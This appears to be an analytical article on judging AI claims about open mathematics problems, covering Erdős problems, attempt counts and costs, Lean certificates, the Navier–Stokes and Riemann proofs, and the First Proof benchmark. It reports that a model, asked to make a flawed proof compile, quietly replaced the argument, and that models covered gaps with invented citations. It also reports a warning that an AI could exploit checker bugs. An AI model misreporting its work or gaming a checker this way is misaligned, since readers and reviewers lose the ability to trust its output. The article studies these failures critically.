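The points at 2ʲ and −2ʲ on the horizontal axis are equally far from any given point on the vertical axis, so the n/2 points on the horizontal axis give only n/4 different distances. The other points on the vertical axis add fewer than n/2, so the total is below 3n/4. The same argument works for points on the horizontal axis. A circle can cross each axis at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would pass through two on each. By a standard theorem about chords, the product of two of the powers of 2 would then equal the product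 of two of the powers of 3, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it works by putting half the points on a single line. Erdős had asked the question elsewhere with the extra condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this construction. Aletheia also tried that version and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count the problem as only partly solved, although the correct proof fully resolves the problem as it was worded on Bloom's site at the time.

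Lean can't fix this kind of problem, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it was given. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems that people had already stated in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. For problem 138, for example, it had proved only a variant.

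Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved were open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and one of the most active users of Bloom's site, similarly cautions in an online list of caveats, summarised by The Decoder, that a problem may have been open for 50 years without anyone seriously trying to solve it.

### How many attempts failed?

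Both DeepMind teams disclosed how many problems they had tried, which is unusual. In a January post, Tao (2026) explained that people have little reason to report that an AI tool made no progress, and that such reports spread less widely. He recommended a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records both failures and successes, and whose results suggested a true success rate of only one or two per cent on the Erdős problems. With more than 600 problems open, that rate would still produce between 6 and 12 solutions. Tao thought the AI contributions were impressive, though mostly on the easier problems. A few months later, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

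Readers can infer very little about a system's reliability from a success unless they know how many attempts it made. Suppose a system has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 95% for a system with p = 1% that makes 300 attempts, and 97% for a system with p = 50% that makes five. If the developer of either system announces one solution without the number of attempts, readers can't tell which system produced it.

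But a valid proof is valid no matter how many other attempts failed. In the speedrun, noise makes the best of 100 useless changes look like an improvement, whereas retrying can't make a false theorem true. One real solution is therefore enough to show that a system can solve the problem. Proofs have to be checked strictly, though, because even a referee who rarely accepts flawed proofs will accept some if there are enough of them.

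The clearest example is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the answer, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Epoch AI complains that companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind results like this one. OpenAI could have made one attempt or thousands, which matters to anyone hoping to use the model on another problem. Either way, the result shows that an AI system can produce a proof like this.

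In a similar case from machine learning, the number of attempts is known. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five papers that had received special recognition at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code. They then asked an agent running GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. The agent ran three times on each task, and only 1 of the 15 runs did so.

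The task in that run was to explain a model's predictions from data recorded over time. The agent scored 0.589 on one of the two measures, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method. On the other, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The reported overall improvement of 11.5% averages a 31% gain over the baseline on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second. Across all three runs, the agent averaged only 0.329 on the first measure, well below the baseline.

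Someone who saw only the best score could truthfully say that an AI agent had beaten a prize-worthy paper. But one success in 15 runs leaves the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 32%. Results didn't improve when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task more computing (another 12 hours and $10). The success rate is also out of date, because GPT-5 is now an old model.

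### 68 problems at $300 each

In his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed four weaknesses in the evidence on AI and open problems, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote. Developers announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the cost, and they don't make clear how much people helped. It is also hard to know how much of a solution was already in the literature.

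Human help can be subtle and leave no trace in the finished proof. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was.

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, fixes the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, requiring that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He had previously criticised using his whole site as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. He admits that the selection is personal, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), a favourite topic of his.

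Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It works without internet access or human help and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A program called Comparator then checks the proof in a separate environment. It rejects proofs that add assumptions or change the definition of a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

Of the five models that Epoch AI tested, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the others solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded that result because of its cost. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test program used those of an older model, which were about half as high. At Astra's real prices, the disproof had cost $405.

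They put the cost of the run at roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each. But because of the pricing mistake, the attempts that ran out of budget had used between $545 and $572 each, so the actual bill was probably closer to $37,000. The extra money doesn't inflate the score, since an attempt that failed with more than $300 would presumably have failed with $300 too.

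Epoch AI made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

All of this cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so roughly 98% of the money went on attempts that failed. A company could impress people by truthfully reporting that Astra solved problem 74 for $47, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt at another problem needs to know the total cost.

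In its May study, DeepMind reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means per problem attempted, then at $300 per problem, the nine resolved statements cost about $12,000 each.

The table also shows that a 3% score doesn't mean a 3% chance on every problem. Astra solved two of the conjectures every time it tried and never solved most of the others. The failures aren't conclusive, though, because Astra made only about three attempts at each of the 56 conjectures. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

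Some failures may also reflect the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the original only cited. A model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finished translating the argument into Lean.

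Problem 1 shows why these five solutions are a different kind of result from most of the earlier ones. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers where every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

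This is probably the oldest Erdős problem that had remained open, and it is not obscure. Even so, Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have not properly digested the five proofs. The proof for problem 1 doesn't specify how large n has to be, and Bloom found it easier to understand after recasting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He also compared the repeated solutions and found that, at first glance, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, while the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. Repeated attempts can therefore show how often a system succeeds and whether it has one route to a solution or several.

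The number of solved problems has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. At least 12 of the 17 are conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's tests two months earlier. The total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so 17 out of 68 isn't a success rate for any model. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately from its benchmark runs partly for this reason and partly because future models may learn the published proofs during training. None of the models it had tested by then had training data recent enough to include them.

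A list of open problems protects against published prior art, but unpublished work is harder to trace. Suppose a laboratory has studied an enzyme for years without publishing its findings, and its researchers describe them to an AI model. The model's developer then announces that the model helped discover how the enzyme works. A search of published papers would miss the most important earlier work. The developer's claim might still be fair if the model added something the laboratory didn't know. To find out, someone would have to compare what the researchers told the model with its replies, which requires records of their exchanges as well as the finished result.

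## The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, checked by machine before they were understood

Every mathematician knows the seven Millennium Prize Problems, whereas many Erdős problems are obscure. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Within eleven weeks in 2026, AI systems helped produce apparent solutions to two of them. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must always keep doing so. OpenAI's answer is no, because solutions to the equations of fluid motion can "blow up", or break down after a finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

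Mathematicians normally accept a proof because specialists have followed the argument. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both came with Lean code, so computers could check them before anyone understood them.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from Lean's axioms, its basic assumptions. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A grader has to trust the kernel but not the proof's author, whether a professor or a language model.

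The kernel can have bugs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns that some past ones allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs. But in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) also notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had been. The usual protection is to run several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would catch alone. Separately written kernels are much closer to independent checks than two reviewers of the same paper are.

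Even with a perfect kernel, people must confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, that the proof has no gaps or extra axioms, and that any accompanying paper contains the same argument. Gaps are the easiest to find, because an author who skips a step has to write "sorry" in its place, and Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

The statement is harder to check because its meaning depends on definitions. González (2025) announced on a Lean forum, in *MENTA v6*, that he had formally proved a certain condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, without using "sorry". Five minutes later another user pointed to a line labelled in a comment as a placeholder for the zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, so a theorem about a placeholder doesn't establish anything about the hypothesis.

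Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a subtler example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The task is to prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, where r = 1/(n + 1) and n is the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. The algebra is trivial, but n doesn't exist, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Functions in Lean must return something, however. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof after checking that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, without checking that the original definition makes sense.

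Such errors can affect a whole project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, wrote in the *Zulip Chat Archive* in December 2025 that he had always resisted the idea of trusting AI to formalise definitions.

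### A false proof that becomes a correct one

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution as a paper in ordinary mathematical language and as Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues published a study showing that the two don't match.

They first illustrate the problem with a small theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately bad proof based on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are at least zero for x ≥ −1. Both steps are wrong. The factors multiply out to x³ + x² − x − 1, not p(x), and the first factor is −1 at x = 0.

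The researchers asked the model to write this argument in Lean and make sure the code compiled. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square can't be negative, and x + 1 is at least zero when x ≥ −1, so the theorem is true. Someone who saw only the bad proof and a message that Lean had accepted its "translation" would conclude that the bad proof was right.

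This can happen whenever developers define success as code that compiles. The AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, but Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal theorem, not whether it follows the original text. If the original argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by replacing it.

### Four derivatives or five

One mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution concerns Lemma 8.6. In the lemma, F is a smooth function of two variables that repeats in two directions. N takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function whose derivative in that direction is F. The paper bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m using the size of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

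The paper's count comes from writing F as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers.

- If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the wave with frequency k has a height of at most about 1/|k|^(m+4).
- Undoing the derivative can make the wave larger by a factor of about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies it by up to |k|^m, leaving about 1/|k|³.

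Roughly 2πr frequencies lie at distance about r from zero, so adding up all the waves is like adding up r × 1/r³, or 1/r², for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. That sum is finite, which gives the bound. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and ends with 1/|k|⁴, whose sum is also finite.

Four derivatives therefore seem to be enough, and the paper's bound looks correct. The Lean theorem is also true but weaker, because it requires one more derivative of F to reach the same kind of conclusion. Since F is smooth, it has derivatives of every order, so the extra requirement may well be harmless. But the Lean theorem doesn't establish the bound printed in the paper, and a reader who trusts that bound because of the certificate is mistaken about what Lean checked.

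The other mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail is larger and occurs in an argument that two solutions of the same equations must be identical. One step bounds the effect of the pressure difference between the solutions. The Lean version of this bound includes an extra quantity, which measures how sharply the velocity difference varies from place to place, and the proof takes a substantially different route. The researchers find the two bounds hard to compare, though both are steps towards showing that the difference between the solutions is zero.

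Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. They do accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, writing that it "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

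If so, Lean has checked one of the proofs, and referees need to read the other as they would any other paper. OpenAI could instead have written its paper from the finished Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to check that translation, since an AI can misdescribe a formal proof as easily as it can mistranslate a written one.

### An impossibility theorem about translation

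The study also makes the much broader claim that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". The argument extends the example of x + y = n to arbitrary polynomial equations with at least nine unknowns besides n. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell whether there is a smallest n for which such an equation has no solution, even if the algorithm can consult an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. More complicated versions of the question can't always be answered even with more powerful devices. A translator that always gave the right answer, either a faithful translation or a report that the text can't be translated, would have to solve all of these problems, so it can't exist.

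However, the theorem shows only that every translator must fail on some texts, not that it will fail on a particular one. Similarly, no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether it will stop, but programmers can often prove that a particular program will. In the x + y = n example, one line of algebra settles the question. The theorem also does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know".

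The two mismatches found in OpenAI's work are good evidence that people can check a real text. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in each passage, it described them in under four minutes. Checking them by hand was delicate and took much longer. The practical obstacle is that longer proofs take more work to check, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

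### The dispute over unpublished work

A Lean certificate also doesn't show where the ideas in a proof came from. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem for months before OpenAI's announcement, also using an OpenAI model. In *Proof* (2026), The Week's roundup of press comment, they accuse OpenAI of having "ripped off their unpublished work". OpenAI denies this, and the columnist Zeynep Tufekci asks whether the company would even be able to tell if it had.

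Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Alpöge works for one of OpenAI's main competitors. On 20 November he and Buckmaster announced their own solution, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. The announcement is good evidence that they were doing serious work on the problem, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents had access to that work. To settle the matter, someone independent would have to compare the pair's dated drafts with OpenAI's training data and its agents' logs.

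Those logs would be very long, because OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did a total of 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. Some critics call this brute force. That is a fair complaint about the method but, as with the Erdős problems, no reason to doubt the theorem.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the prime numbers can't stray far from their expected frequency. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below one trillion. Under the hypothesis, the error in the best simple estimate of that number is at most around one million, the square root of a trillion, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly.

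Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks. By his account, he steered the research towards a promising approach, but near the end Claude "far outpaced" him and used mathematics that he hasn't yet mastered. He published a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files. Reading them at one line a second would take about 200 days without a break. (Some reports give the length as 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later apologised for as a joke, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).)

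The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describe how volunteers ruled out the main ways a Lean certificate can be misleading.

| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
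| The theorem isn't really the Riemann hypothesis | Two independent tools compared it with the definition already in Mathlib | Exact match |
| The proof assumes something unproved | Andrew Sutherland of MIT examined the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through | Several separately written checkers examined the proof | All accepted it |
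| The files contain code that interferes with the checker | The checkers ran on an exported copy that can't execute code | Accepted |

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also repeated the checks and found no errors.

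Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. It could also be wrong if the definition of the Riemann hypothesis were faulty, since all the checkers rely on it. This is unlikely, because the definition is only a few lines long and was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed. A specialist can read those lines even though she can't read the proof. Alpöge didn't publish a full paper, so unlike with Navier–Stokes, there is no written proof for the Lean code to contradict.

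The certificate has limits that headlines can easily omit. Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis, but unwire.hk notes that it covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians have made similar conjectures about many others.

### A rival proof that people can read

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier but hadn't finished it.

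Specialists can follow the argument in Masullo's draft but can't yet be sure it is right, which is the opposite of the problem with Alpöge's code. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem that’s baffled mathematicians* reports that several people, with help from AI, have found potential problems that Masullo will have to address. If he succeeds, the draft could be very valuable even though Alpöge's proof came out first, because it might explain why the hypothesis is true.

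The "de Bruijn factor" is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains. Dividing 17.4 million lines by Masullo's 900 pages would be meaningless, since his argument may be completely different. Nobody has yet written a human version of Alpöge's proof, so nobody knows how much of its length is essential.

### Claims that outsiders can't check as easily

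OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of subatomic particles, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Whether it does is another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI hasn't released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and, according to Hindustan Times, "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

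Caution is reasonable, since a wrong proof of that length would waste a lot of people's time. But until the committee publishes the proof, outsiders can judge only OpenAI's announcement. They can't look for errors, test the definitions or tell whether the ideas are new. Five careful readers may reach the right verdict, but everyone else has to take their word for it. With the Riemann proof, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks.

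OpenAI's claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, from the same day, is easier to assess because the company released the model's output. The specialists helping to organise the independent review disagree about how welcome the result would be. In The Standard, Ryan Williams says he feels vindicated because he had publicly doubted the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, would have preferred to hear about the disproof from a person who could explain how they thought of it. He thinks that thought process is often more valuable than the solution.

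### Is a proof that nobody understands a full advance?

Part of the Riemann proof's value doesn't depend on understanding it. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the hypothesis is true, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that a correct proof confirms them immediately. A mathematician who relies on one of these results no longer needs to add "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", even if she hasn't read Alpöge's code.

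Almost everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A certificate of correctness can't show whether the proof contains either. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, likewise describes proofs as valuable for both the certainty and the understanding they give.

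The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further in her comments in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* She doesn't think the AI-generated proof is mathematics at all, and compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which would be a triumph for helicopters but not for mountaineering. The comparison is a little unfair, because a Lean proof contains every step of the argument, whereas a helicopter leaves no path for climbers. But the proof has far too many steps for anyone to follow without a guide.

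Rubinstein has already drafted an explanation of the methods in the Riemann proof, and other researchers are trying to shorten the proof. When OpenAI released its proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, mathematicians identified the main idea and built on it within weeks. The Riemann proof may take much longer to understand. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

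In the meantime, a wrong explanation could be worse than none. Bastounis and colleagues warn that people might accept a faulty written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean had verified a different one. They would then believe a true hypothesis for the wrong reason, and might use the faulty argument on other problems.

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for either problem. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. In September the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, says people haven't yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution with as much confidence as the Riemann proof.

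On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said the Riemann announcement had "enormous historic significance", but predicted that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute wants both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Lean has provided very strong evidence of correctness. Only people who understand the proof will be able to judge whether its 17 million lines contain a new idea that mathematicians can use elsewhere or are a very long combination of known methods.

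## First Proof and what mathematicians could grade

Computers checked the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, and other mathematicians must read them to find mistakes. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests whether AI systems can write such proofs. Its problems come from current research and have solutions that haven't been published yet, so the graders know an answer exists but a system can't look it up. Since June 2026 the project has also published specialists' referee reports, which are good evidence about the graders as well as the systems.

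### Ten problems and a week in February

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) began with ten questions that eleven mathematicians took from their own work. They published the questions in February but kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Each answer had a proof of at most five pages.

The organisers tested public models on the problems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

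Anyone could then work on the problems for a week. On 14 February OpenAI posted ten attempts by an unreleased model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six were likely to be correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to at least five. After seeing the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, the company had concluded that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. Pachocki had based his count on feedback from experts, who had apparently missed the error.

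OpenAI's attempts weren't one-shot either. The model was still in training, and it solved problems 9 and 10 first and others over the following days. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, or asked it to expand a proof after experts commented. For some problems, staff picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed all of this and admitted that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

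Other entries were just as hard to interpret. Scientific American reported that several seemed to come from weeklong conversations that mathematicians had checked, although the rules disallowed human mathematical input. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by the outside team of Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, reports two problems as "AI-solved", with both proofs still under audit. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. It puts the collective total at six or more of the ten problems, but nobody could turn that total into a score for any one system.

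### The June test

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 specialists to grade the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they chose ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Contributors first tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems after models pointed to published work that made them easy, and no model solved any of the final ten. The test therefore leans towards problems that are hard for AI, although the page limit excludes long arguments.

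Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt for each problem, and the other three were scaffolds built by academics. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a system from UCLA relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each had 24 hours and no human help.

The editors hid the systems' names behind those of animals and gave each answer to two or three referees, who chose one of four grades:

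- *Essentially flawless* meant that any objections were about style.
- *Minor revisions* meant that there were a few errors that someone could readily correct.
- *Major revisions* meant that the strategy might work but that repairing the proof would take significant work.
- *Reject* meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as passes. Some referees were unsure how to tell the grades apart, so the editors gave them a test for separating minor from major revisions. A mistake was minor if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix it that she wouldn't need to check the fix.

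| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random heat equation | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattices | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
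| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Operator algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, says the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. The uncertainty presumably comes from problem 6, which ProofCouncil didn't answer because of errors at OpenAI's end. The organisers think ProofCouncil could plausibly have passed it, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem.

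UCLA's system passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at 41 times the cost, whereas ProofCouncil's extra work produced two solutions that no other system found. Momus's score is less informative because, according to its developers, technical faults corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

### How far the referees agreed

The editors' summaries describe referees choosing different grades for only 2 of the 39 answers. In both cases the grades were adjacent, and the referees agreed on whether the answer passed. For example, one referee judged ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 essentially flawless, while another thought it needed minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to understand. The first referee had also noticed a misleading description of the strategy, but didn't mind because the proof never relied on it.

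This agreement is impressive, though the task made it easier. Mathematicians probably agree more readily about correctness than about anything else, and unlike conference reviewers, these referees didn't have to decide whether a result was important enough to publish. They also met in one place and could ask one another for mathematical clarification, so their reports weren't completely independent. The summaries may also leave out smaller differences.

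Abouzaid and colleagues don't report how long each answer took to referee, but the 30 referees read the answers at a two-day meeting and wrote at least 78 reports, so each report took at most about three quarters of a day on average. Repairing an answer could take much longer. One referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to fix ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10, which only a few specialists could understand as written.

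Even correct answers could be hard to check. A referee who found UCLA's proof for problem 6 essentially flawless also called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. None of the answers to problem 2 included a diagram, which geometers need to check such constructions.

### The gap in problem 8

The other disagreement was over ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, which is about matroids, abstract versions of arrangements of points, lines and planes. In ordinary space, you can swap every line through a fixed point with the plane through that point at right angles to it. The swap reverses containment, so if a line lies in a plane, the line's partner contains the plane's partner. Swapping twice returns everything to its original place. The question in problem 8 is whether a swap of this kind on a matroid extends to a larger collection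 of objects called tropical linear spaces, and the answer is yes.

Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed the problem, divided the solution into three steps: seeing that the answer is yes, constructing the larger swap, and verifying that it always produces objects of the right kind. They expected AI systems to have the most trouble with the verification.

ProofCouncil's proof depended on the claim that the objects described by one of its equations fit inside one another in the right way. ProofCouncil presented this as a known fact and cited two works, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees concluded that the claim isn't in the literature.

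The referees all saw the gap but debated whether it called for major revisions or rejection. They thought the missing fact was probably true, which favoured major revisions. But proving it would take substantial work, and after a lot of thought they had only some ideas for how to do it, which favoured rejection. They couldn't settle the matter by reading the answer more carefully, because whether the strategy could be saved depended on mathematics that nobody had done.

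The editors chose rejection. UCLA's answer also had major gaps in two lemmas (intermediate results), but both referees recommended major revisions because they thought an expert might be able to complete the proof with substantial effort. Neither answer passed, so the choice between rejection and major revisions didn't affect the scores, but it would matter to a mathematician deciding whether an AI-written draft was worth repairing.

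### Errors hidden behind citations

Referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems proved routine steps in great detail and hurried past the hardest one, often covering the gap with a citation. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, and deduced the answer from it in a few easy steps. The theorem was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove, and it does not appear in Guth's paper, as all three referees noticed.

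ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler mistake on problem 5, which asks whether a system can have more than one long-run statistical pattern. The system is described by an equation for heat flow with random noise and an extra push where the temperature is zero. The proof treated a published result as holding for every starting state, when it held only for almost every one. The exceptions have a total probability of zero under the known pattern, but a second pattern could consist entirely of them, so the result did not settle whether one exists. According to the summary, a non-expert would have had difficulty isolating the error.

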